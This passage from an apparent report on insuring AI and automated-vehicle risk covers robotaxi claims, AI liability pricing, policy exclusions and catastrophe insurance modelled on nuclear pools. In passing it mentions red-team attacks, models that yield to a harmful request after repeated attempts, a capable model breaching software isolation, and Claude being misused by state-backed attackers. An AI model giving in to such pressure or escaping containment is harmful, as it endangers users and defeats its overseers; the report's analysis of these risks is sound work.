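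Software is harder to price because credibility formulas assume that the underlying risk stays the same, while Jang treats each release as a change in the insured driver. The forecast for Boston had a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles, about a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, Boston's closest match. The forecast appears to assume an average software version, but the version that most of the cars were running had about six times the baseline crash rate in Jang's model. That difference may arise only because the model assigned too many miles to the less common versions, since the public data do not give miles by version. Either way, the price depends more on the choice of version than on the choice of city.

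### What a comparison with human drivers leaves out

A software fault can affect a whole fleet of automated vehicles at once. The human driving record contains nothing comparable, because human drivers do not all acquire the same fault overnight. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars had made the same mistake in predicting how the truck would move, and Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet. In Wuhan, a software update reportedly caused a widespread robotaxi outage, according to Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in the US, China, and Europe*.

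Claims would be slow to reveal such a fault. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026. If a release quadrupled its injury claims from 0.08 to 0.32 per million miles, the first 10 million miles, or about three weeks' driving, would produce about three claims instead of one. Some of these would not arrive for months, so an insurer that waits for claims would notice the fault much later than one that reads the crash reports.

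The size of a claim may also change. Most injury claims against drivers depend on proving negligence, and the driver's policy limit often caps the payment. California required only $15,000 of injury cover per person until 2025. Someone injured by a robotaxi can instead bring a product defect claim against a large company that can pay far more. In August 2025 a Miami jury put most of the blame for a 2019 crash on the driver but still ordered Tesla, whose driver-assistance system was on, to pay about $243 million. That is as much as 8,100 injury claims of $30,000. The Swiss Re studies measured how often people claim, not how much each claim costs. If each claim cost several times as much, 92% fewer claims would not cut the pure premium by 92%.

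The Cruise case shows how much a car's response after a collision can matter. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have known that she was under the car.

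Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. According to press reports, it settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A study of crash frequency would count only one injury crash, started by another driver. Cruise's insurers could not have used human drivers' claims to estimate what a company's dealings with its regulator might cost.

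### Who has to pay, and how much cover they need

California's 2012 law allowing companies to test automated vehicles requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The legislature set the figure without any calculation, and there were no driverless claims on which to base one. The federal minimum for large interstate buses is also $5 million, but the statute does not mention buses. The figure was far above the $30,000 per accident that California then required of ordinary drivers for injuries they caused.

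The $5 million requirement applies to each manufacturer, regardless of fleet size. Required cover therefore works out to $500,000 per car for a company testing ten cars and $5,000 per car for one testing a thousand. The reported Cruise settlement would have used up the full $5 million.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 focuses on who pays first. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Insurers can limit what they pay a policyholder who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update. The Act lets insurers keep their usual policies and claims procedures, but they have to pursue the manufacturer themselves.

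The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a licensing system, which the government planned to bring fully into force in late 2027, and makes the company behind the driving system legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. Its safety principles require vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in the Swiss Re and IIHS studies, but insurers will find it harder to measure because nobody keeps a separate claims record for careful and competent drivers.

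Germany changed less. According to Allianz's *Liability and Safety*, the legislature kept its existing system, under which victims do not have to prove fault, and adjusted only the liability limits. For automated driving, it doubled the maximum for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million. Allianz also wants a Europe-wide database of accidents in automated mode, which would give insurers a common record instead of one company's figures. Allianz Partners, another part of the group, is working with Waymo on insurance and claims for its planned services in London and Munich.

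### Charging by the automated mile

Most automated driving on American roads still has a person in the driver's seat, who must watch the road and is usually liable for a crash. These drivers switch the software on and off during a journey, so a single annual premium covers two different risks. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners, starting in Arizona, that would charge about half the usual rate per mile when Tesla's supervised driving software is on. Data from the car shows which miles qualify.

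The per-mile charge solves the exposure problem, but setting the discount requires comparing similar miles. Suppose insuring a mile costs 8 cents on city streets and 4 cents on motorways, and a driver uses the software on motorways and drives manually in the city. The automated miles would cost half as much as the manual ones even if the software made no difference. To measure the software's effect, an insurer would have to compare automated and manual miles on the same kinds of road, preferably by the same drivers. It would also have to decide how to count a crash in which the driver took over just before impact. For supervised systems, NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the software was on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious enough, for example if it killed someone or set off an airbag.

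Testing the discount against claims would take a long time. If supervised driving produced liability claims at half the rate of Swiss Re's human baseline, there would be about two per million miles. Reaching 1,082 claims would take about 530 million miles, or a year's driving by about 66,000 cars each covering 8,000 miles with the software on. Tesla normally releases several versions a year, so many of those claims would involve versions that drivers no longer used.

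## Commercial AI liability: priced as software, as cyber risk or by testing

Insurers of automated vehicles can compare a car's claims with those of human drivers on the same streets. Insurers of businesses that sell or use AI have no such benchmark, because few employers record how many mistakes their clerks, lawyers or customer-service staff make per task. Business uses of AI also vary much more than driving does. One company may use AI to summarise documents, while another may let an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) approve payments.

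By late 2026 insurers had borrowed from several older products to cover AI companies. Some treat them as software companies and charge by revenue. Others add AI questions to a cyber policy. A few set the price from how often a model fails in tests, or audit a system before they will insure it. The market is still small, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* described the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial". Meanwhile, many large general insurers are preparing to exclude AI.

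### Charging by revenue or by cyber rating

Technology companies usually carry errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a customer sues because a product or service failed. They can buy it from insurers such as Hiscox, Hartford or Vouch and add coverage for AI through an endorsement, an amendment to the standard policy. The insurer bases the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for payroll software, and does not test the AI.

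Pricing AI liability as software borrows the loss rate, exposure base and most of the wording of existing software liability insurance. A company selling payroll software and one selling an agent that negotiates refunds would pay about the same premium if each had $20 million of revenue and 100 staff. Yet payroll software does a fixed job predictably, while the agent responds to whatever a customer types. If the agent causes more claims, its maker also has more reason to buy the policy.

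Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, defended such crude measures. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and pointed out that company size and sector had been good enough to keep cyber insurance profitable overall. That is true over the long run, but the same measures did not predict the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021.

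Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure when AI use is growing much faster than revenue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, estimated that each year from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled while an index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold. Incidents per unit of use thus fell to about 44% of the previous year's level. An insurer charging by use could have cut its rate by more than half each year, while one charging by revenue would have had to double its rate for customers whose revenue stayed the same. Trout and colleagues warned that the data were noisy and combined very different kinds of incident.

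Also among cyber insurers, CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Cowbell added AI factors to its cyber ratings in July. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers risks including poisoned training data, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it does not cover a business that only uses ChatGPT.

A company's cyber rating may be a poor guide to its AI risk. Cyber insurers can scan a customer's network from outside, but a scan cannot show how much authority an AI agent has or which payments need a person's approval. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, the risk specialist Erin Kenneally said standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, so the figure needs some caution. If it is roughly right,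 a discount for secure logins has little to do with most AI losses.

### Performance guarantees

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018. Its *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model falls short, Munich Re covers the customers' losses. Its underwriters first review how the vendor built the model and keeps it up to date, then use past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to miss its target.

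Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) seminar explained Munich Re's approach by analogy with reinsurance. A reinsurer can treat an insurer's policies as a portfolio with an expected loss ratio and agree to pay when the actual ratio is higher. An AI model is likewise a portfolio of predictions with an expected error rate, and the insurer pays for errors beyond that rate. Munich Re therefore structures its contract like reinsurance and takes the loss rate from the model's own record.

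Suppose a payment company handles 20,000 fraudulent transactions a year, and each one that its model misses costs $500. If an insurer guarantees that the model will catch 99% of them, it pays for any misses beyond 200. The price of the guarantee depends on the chance that the model's performance will drift, which the insurer estimates from the model's past results.

| Year | Probability | Miss rate | Misses | Misses above 200 | Insurer pays |
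|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model performs as tested | 80% | 0.7% | 140 | 0 | $0 |
| Moderate drift | 15% | 1.2% | 240 | 40 | $20,000 |
| Severe drift | 5% | 2.0% | 400 | 200 | $100,000 |

expected loss = 15% × $20,000 + 5% × $100,000 = $8,000

premium = $8,000 / 0.65 = $12,308

The average miss rate is 0.84%, which is better than the guarantee, so an insurer that looked only at the average would expect to pay nothing. Nearly all of the price comes from the chance of drift. If the chance of severe drift were 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of normal performance were correspondingly lower, the premium would rise to $20,000. Two years of a model's results provide little evidence for choosing between 5% and 10%.

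Munich Re says this cover suits frequent, small errors that add up. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers broader liability cover. Its policies cover underperformance, invented answers and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems to inform its underwriting.

### From an audit to a premium

AIUC launched in July 2025, selling a safety standard, an audit and insurance together (Fortune, 2025). A customer must first meet the standard, AIUC-1. Auditors check the customer's safeguards and procedures, and testers run thousands of simulated attacks to try to make its AI system misbehave. The testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. AIUC then offers up to $50 million of cover. Its first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

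*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets out a general pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

An insurer can estimate severity partly from older claims, because a data breach or bad financial advice may cost about the same whether a person or an AI caused it. Test attacks on the system help to set an upper limit on the damage. To estimate probability, testers measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. Ideally, the insurer measures exposure by the amount of AI use, such as the number of requests sent to the model.

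Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 500,000 customer conversations a year. Testers simulate 2,000 conversations and find four in which the agent makes a false statement that could cost the customer money. Assume one in 500 such errors leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $15,000.

error rate = 4 / 2,000 = 0.2%

expected errors = 0.2% × 500,000 = 1,000 a year

expected claims = 1,000 / 500 = 2 a year

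expected loss = 2 × $15,000 = $30,000

The insurer might multiply this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.25 for the financial sector and 1.2 for accumulation, and allow 35% of the premium for expenses and profit:

premium = $30,000 × 0.9 × 1.25 × 1.2 / 0.65 = $62,308

The premium is about 12 cents per conversation. The loadings for bad years, expenses and capital are also uncertain. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, multiplied expected losses by 2.95 to cover them. The same multiplier would give the bank a premium of $88,500.

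Four failures are too few to measure the error rate well. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 failures, which would put the premium between $17,000 and $160,000. But the insurer can run more tests at little expense. If the failure rate stayed the same over 200,000 simulated conversations, the uncertainty would shrink to about 10% either way. Trout stresses this advantage over early nuclear power, whose insurers could not run thousands of reactors to see how many failed.

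More tests of this kind would not improve the assumption that one error in 500 becomes a claim. Most customers never notice an error, or complain without suing. If the true figure were one in 5,000, the premium would fall to $6,231. The Insurance Thought Leadership article argued that underwriters need evidence linking a test result to claim frequency and then to the cost of claims, and that no insurer had publicly shown that link.

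*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) offers partial support for pricing from an agent's behaviour. In its simulation, a flat price for each product differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for prices based on records of what each agent did. However, the simulation generated both the records and the losses from the same underlying failure probability, so it shows how much informative records would be worth to an insurer, but not whether real records are that informative.

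### Where the measured error rate fails

A hallucination rate, the share of answers that a model makes up, depends on the questions, who judges the answers and the model version. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". A customer-service agent may do well on test questions but badly with an angry customer who keeps changing the subject. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend tests over long conversations, in which a system that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the tenth attempt.

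Testing a model cannot show how often criminals will attack it, and the frequency of losses from deliberate attacks depends on that number, as in cyber insurance. Munich Re suggests simulating many attempts to extract private data and using the success rate to estimate the frequency of losses. But if 2% of attacks succeed, a system that faces 50 attacks a year would have one breach on average, and one that faces 5,000 would have 100.

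An error rate also doesn't show which errors the model makes. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas, 2021) argues that the threshold of evidence a yes-or-no model needs for a yes, which the developer chooses, affects the developer's liability. Suppose a model screens 10,000 scans and makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1%. If a missed disease costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $100, then 10 misses and 90 false alarms cost about $1 million, while 50 of each cost about $5 million. The paper proposes that the insurance contract require a threshold that takes the worst losses into account.

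Model updates can make a good test result out of date. The company that sells an application often does not control the underlying model, and Munich Re cited research in which GPT-4's performance on some tasks worsened over time. If a model's performance worsens, Munich Re may suspend the guarantee, change the performance threshold or adjust its fee. These steps protect the insurer, but suspending the guarantee leaves the customer without cover when it is most useful.

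Model improvements also make pricing harder, because customers give better models more responsibility. Trout and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents can complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. A quarterly test is therefore a better guide than an annual questionnaire, but the insurer still sets its price before it knows what the customer will use the next model for.

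The third difficulty is that many customers depend on the same few models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80% of business use of such models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Testing 500 customers independently may find a low error rate for each and still miss a fault that they all share.

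Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with the model provider. Enforcing this exclusion requires detailed logs, since it is often impossible to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the way the customer set it up. The exclusion also leaves a gap in coverage, because OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months of fees. A company that had paid $60,000 in that period and faced $2 million of claims could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, and nothing from an insurer with this exclusion.

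Repeated errors also complicate the policy wording. Suppose a chatbot invents a refund policy and 1,000 customers each claim $800. With a $10,000 deductible per claim, the insurer pays nothing if these count as 1,000 separate claims and $790,000 if they count as one. Trout and colleagues want insurance policies to state explicitly whether similar errors from one source count as a single loss.

### The new exclusions

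Most American general liability policies use forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional endorsements that let insurers exclude generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The form defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code, so the same exclusion applies to a simple image generator and an agent with access to a company's bank account.

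More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, mostly using the ISO forms, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. These figures come from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use one.

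Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's endorsement excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose someone injured by falling scaffolding sues a builder and alleges, among other things, that the builder used AI to schedule safety inspections. The insurer could refuse the claim even if the software had nothing to do with the accident. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

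The insurers' stated reasons are the size of the risk and the lack of data. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said it expected claims to become more common. Lyons described the fear that AI turns an isolated mistake into a repeated one. A badly calibrated camera system on a production line, for example, could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. Insurers have little loss history for pricing such repeated errors.

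The exclusions may leave fewer gaps in cover than they appear to. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted an analysis by Aon that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover was available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. However, a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If employment insurance covers a biased hiring tool, for example, it does not matter that a cyber policy would not. A better measure would be the number of risks that no policy covers.

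Some insurers see a business opportunity in this gap. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand" from companies that want the cover back. In October 2026 Harbor, a new company, raised $10 million to monitor customers' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

### Silent AI

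Older insurance policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI, until the insurer adds an exclusion. This is called silent cover. A general liability policy could pay if an AI-controlled machine injures a bystander, and an employment policy could pay for biased hiring decisions. Trout and colleagues estimated that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. Insurers had generally not considered AI when they set the premiums for these policies, and their claims records may not separate AI losses from others.

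Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They argued that silent AI can be harder to resolve than silent cyber, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. They relied mostly on insurers' public descriptions, so their comparison shows advertised cover and may overstate what insurers would pay.

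Courts may have to settle the boundaries of coverage by interpreting individual words in policies. Cyber policies often refer to the actions of a "user" of a computer system. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by the company's own AI agent. CSIS also described a related dispute over social media. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that its products were addictive. Meta had bought plenty of insurance, but the claims alleged negligent design.

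### The losses so far

Dedicated AI policies have produced few known claims, so insurers mostly look at lawsuits and public incidents. The best-known losses that CSIS listed vary enormously in size.

| Event | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | 812 Canadian dollars | The airline, after losing the case |
| Criminals impersonated Arup's executives with a deepfake | $25 million | A loss for crime insurance, which most companies lack |
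| A company sued Google for defamation over AI search summaries | $110 million claimed | A pending claim when CSIS listed it |
| Authors' copyright case against Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Anthropic, from its own funds |

These four losses average about $409 million, or $45 million without the copyright settlement. Neither figure is useful for pricing, partly because newspapers report unusual cases and partly because the losses come from different processes.

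Copyright cases over training data concern the few companies that build large models. They arise from a decision the developer made once, so they give little information about the customers who use the model. Developers including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also promised to protect business customers against copyright claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, far less than the billions of dollars claimants want.

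Injury suits over chatbots resemble claims against the maker of a defective product. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. Trout and colleagues expect that such cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. As with drugs, injuries may appear long after the company sold the product, and a single design choice affects every user.

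A few settlements of the size Trout and colleagues expect could bankrupt a small chatbot company. Trout pointed out that victims or taxpayers bear the damages an insolvent AI company cannot pay. For those victims, any insurance the company has may matter more than its legal responsibility.

Professional errors are the easiest losses to place in an existing reference class. In 2023 an American lawyer submitted court cases that a chatbot had made up and was admonished by a judge. Professional liability insurers know what it costs when a lawyer misses a deadline or gives bad advice, and an AI mistake of the same kind should cost about as much. Insurers know much less about how often such mistakes will happen, or whether one faulty tool will cause the same mistake at many firms.

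There are also too few cases to price from. Wolfe Research counted about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. Even if every suit became a paid claim, there would be fewer than the 1,082 claims that the stricter credibility rule requires, and they would cover several unrelated kinds of loss.

### The CSIS proposals and the case for existing methods

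CSIS assessed AI against nine conditions for an insurable risk that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association had applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it failed three, struggled with five and met one. CSIS attributed the failures to losses with no clear maximum, losses with no stable average, and customers who know much more about their AI than insurers do. One CSIS summary lists the frequency of losses instead of their average size.

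CSIS considered the third problem the most fundamental. If insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether it has safeguards, they cannot charge careful customers less, and the riskiest companies will be the most eager to buy. Lloyd's underwriters describe a similar difficulty. A 2025 survey covered 144 people in that market, and its organisers found that most answers reflected opinion because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

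Its first recommendation is a database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One part would be voluntary and copy a scheme NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in return for anonymity and some protection from punishment. The other part, compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, would probably need a new law.

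The database would help underwriters learn what goes wrong and which safeguards work, but it would be less useful for calculating a pure premium. The number of voluntary reports depends on how many people choose to report, so it may change when the number of incidents does not. The reports also don't include how much AI was in use, and the same gap prevents anyone from calculating crash rates for robotaxi companies that don't publish their mileage. Trout and colleagues noted that public incident databases rarely include dollar costs. To support a rate, the database would need to collect usage and costs along with the incidents.

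CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad exclusions should be and to make insurers state whether each type of policy covers AI. It proposes a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, and licensed private organisations to verify AI systems against recognised standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of such verifiers, paid for the report. The law professor Gabriel Weil has objected that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replied that the verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check.

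Others think that insurers already have the tools they need. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Computer Weekly that the company's approach works for any "black box" model, and that it treats a hallucination as an ordinary model error of the kind it has insured since 2018. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predicted that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that older policies already cover AI liability, and expected dedicated policies to grow as cyber insurance did.

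The case for existing methods is strong when a model does one task and someone can check its results. Munich Re has tested and insured a mortgage-screening tool of this kind. For generative AI, Munich Re ties each evaluation to a single task and asks the developer to restrict what users can submit. But most agents that businesses now buy do many tasks and accept almost any instruction.

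## Catastrophic losses from frontier AI: the nuclear comparison and its rivals

An insurer can run thousands of test conversations to estimate how often a chatbot makes mistakes, but it cannot estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes this way. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They consider larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, almost uninsurable without the state. No AI disaster on this scale has happened, so anyone pricing one has to use another risk as a reference. The most detailed proposals for insuring the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use nuclear power.

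### Trout's nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a special legal regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat or the kind of target. Developers' liability for these events would be:

- Strict: victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
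- Exclusive: victims could claim only against the developer, and not against its suppliers or the companies that build products on its model.
- Limited: the law would cap the total.

American nuclear law gets much the same effect as exclusive liability by having one insurance policy cover everyone who might be liable. Trout wanted a cap well above what a developer could pay on its own, but doubted that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought they would probably scale back their work instead.

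Trout would also make insurance compulsory, so that developers pay a premium every year instead of facing only a vague future liability. Liability alone gives a company too little reason to prevent a loss that would bankrupt it many times over. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates what the prize is worth.

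In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) found little evidence that the largest developers would be unable to pay in the usual sense. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, though shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth much less. Trout therefore relied more than before on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps competitors as much as the company paying for it.

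The revised proposal applies only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need insurance with a limit of at least about $2 billion, and insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. After talking with insurers, Trout expected a few of them to sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Probably none would sell much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, as reactor owners did, or the government could force insurers into a pool.

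### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout expects insurers to do more than pay claims. They would have to model the causes of a catastrophe, because there would be too few claims to estimate the risk statistically, and inspect developers, because developers know far more about their own systems than insurers do. Insurers would also have to pool their money to cover such a large risk, which would leave no competitor to copy their safety research and undercut them. If insurance were mandatory, customers could not drop it to avoid unwelcome advice.

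American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactors, and its engineers can add a surcharge to the premium. The engineers' ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. Trout reports that the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the board warnings that managers had ignored.

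The evidence that nuclear insurers priced the risk well is weaker. Trout cites a 1981 study that found their premiums implied a serious accident about every 400 reactor-years, and a 1992 NRC study that supported this figure over the engineers' estimate of one in 20,000. But worldwide there has now been one core melt in roughly 4,000 to 10,000 reactor-years, depending on what counts. On that record, the insurers' rate was 10 to 25 times too high, and the engineers' estimate was closer. Nuclear insurance has been profitable, but high premiums and few claims produce a profit even if the risk estimates are wrong.

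An insurer's financial interest in safety also stops at the policy limit. Suppose that better safeguards would cut the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected savings would be:

for society: 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion a year

for an insurer with a $2 billion limit: 0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million a year

The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on those safeguards. A mutual owned by the developers might spend more, because a disaster at one company would damage the others.

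The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price one AI developer's risk against another's. Trout agrees that this would be hard but replies that insurers could still charge by size and sector, which would discourage developers from expanding too fast even if it didn't reward the careful ones. Insurers could also refuse to cover developers that lacked particular safeguards.

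### Reactors and AI models compared

| Feature | Power reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insured units | 95 in the American scheme | A handful of developers |
| Containment | Steel vessel and concrete building | Software isolation, access controls and secrecy of the model's files |
| Limit on damage | Radioactive material in the core, and the people and property within reach | None known |
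| Speed of change | The same reactor runs for decades | A new model every few months |
| Copies | Each reactor has to fail separately | One model serves customers worldwide |
| Deliberate misuse | An attacker has to damage or enter the plant | A customer can misuse a model from anywhere |

The number of reactors or developers matters most for sharing losses after the event. Under the Price-Anderson Act, 95 reactors would each owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, or about $15.8 billion together. Five AI developers would each owe $3.2 billion to raise the same sum, or $3.9 billion if the disaster ruined the company that caused it and left four to pay. Having few developers also makes it slower to learn the risk from experience. Three years without a catastrophe at five developers is only 15 developer-years, and at 95% confidence each developer's annual chance of a catastrophe could still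 be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%.

The nuclear pools scored each reactor on type, use, power, location and containment. An AI insurer could score use, for example by what a model has permission to do. The nearest equivalent to a reactor's power is the computing power used to train the model, but better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. Location matters little for a model that anyone can reach online.

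The nuclear comparison is weakest on containment. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's steel vessel and the containment building held despite the operators' mistakes, and engineers can calculate how much pressure such a building will withstand. Nobody can make a similar calculation for software isolation, which lasts until someone finds a flaw, and a capable model may find it. If others copy a model's files, the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

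The Brookhaven scientists could estimate the damage from the worst reactor accident because they knew what was in the core. But Trout and colleagues can only point to COVID-19 as a comparison for an AI-assisted biological attack. The pandemic caused over $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

A reactor's record also stays relevant for longer than an AI model's. A reactor's safe operation in 1990 is some evidence of how safe the same reactor is today, but an AI model's record soon describes a product that few customers use. A new model can also increase the danger without being faulty. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to ship 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Attackers with a similar model could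 have used the same flaws.

A faulty AI model can fail for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a flaw shared by reactors of one design causes an accident only if something also goes wrong at an individual plant. Trout and colleagues point out that many applications have a backup from another developer, which would limit an outage, and that frequent updates remove old flaws, but neither helps much if the first failure is already catastrophic.

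Misuse makes the frequency of losses depend on criminals and hostile states. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed attackers had used its model Claude against dozens of targets, and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Reactor operators also guard against sabotage, but AI developers give millions of strangers access to their models.

Nuclear power is therefore a better guide to organising the insurance than to pricing it. In both industries, insurers have a few large, technically expert customers and face rare, severe losses, and a single insurer could inspect every customer. But an underwriter can learn almost nothing about an AI developer's accident rate from a reactor's.

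### Cyber attack, terrorism and pandemic

Like AI risk, cyber risk involves shared suppliers, fast change and adaptive attackers. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, and argues that insurers have priced large incidents fairly well, since their loss ratio was only 32.4% in the year of NotPetya. However, about nine-tenths of NotPetya's insured losses fell on policies other than cyber insurance.

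Cyber prices also leave out some of what could go wrong with AI. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework from the modelling firm CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum note that AI can cause harm without an attacker, even when it works exactly as designed. Governments pay little toward cyber losses, even those from the state-backed attacks that insurers exclude.

Terrorism is a closer comparison than nuclear accidents for the deliberate misuse of a powerful model, because attackers choose targets to do as much harm as they can. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. O'Hare airport in Chicago had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it could get only $150 million,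 for $6.9 million, which Trout reports as a more than 275-fold rise in the price per dollar of cover.

Congress then created a federal programme that pays most of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible and charges no premium in advance. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The terrorism record suggests that insurers would charge almost nothing to cover AI catastrophes before the first one and a prohibitive price after it, until the state steps in.

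A pandemic is the natural comparison for a biological attack, or for any failure that spreads worldwide and leaves no unaffected region to share the cost. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers of lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost in court after wrongly believing their policies excluded pandemics. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds provide one market price. They paid investors 6.5% or 11.1% a year above the standard interbank rate, depending on the risk, and investors stood to lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Governments paid most of the cost of COVID-19 by default.

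Much of the damage from these events came from people's reactions. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 2001 attacks caused about $150 billion in total losses in 2026 dollars, of which the lives and property destroyed made up about $56 billion. An AI insurance policy that paid only for direct damage would not cover losses from such reactions.

### An illustration: a $1 billion policy

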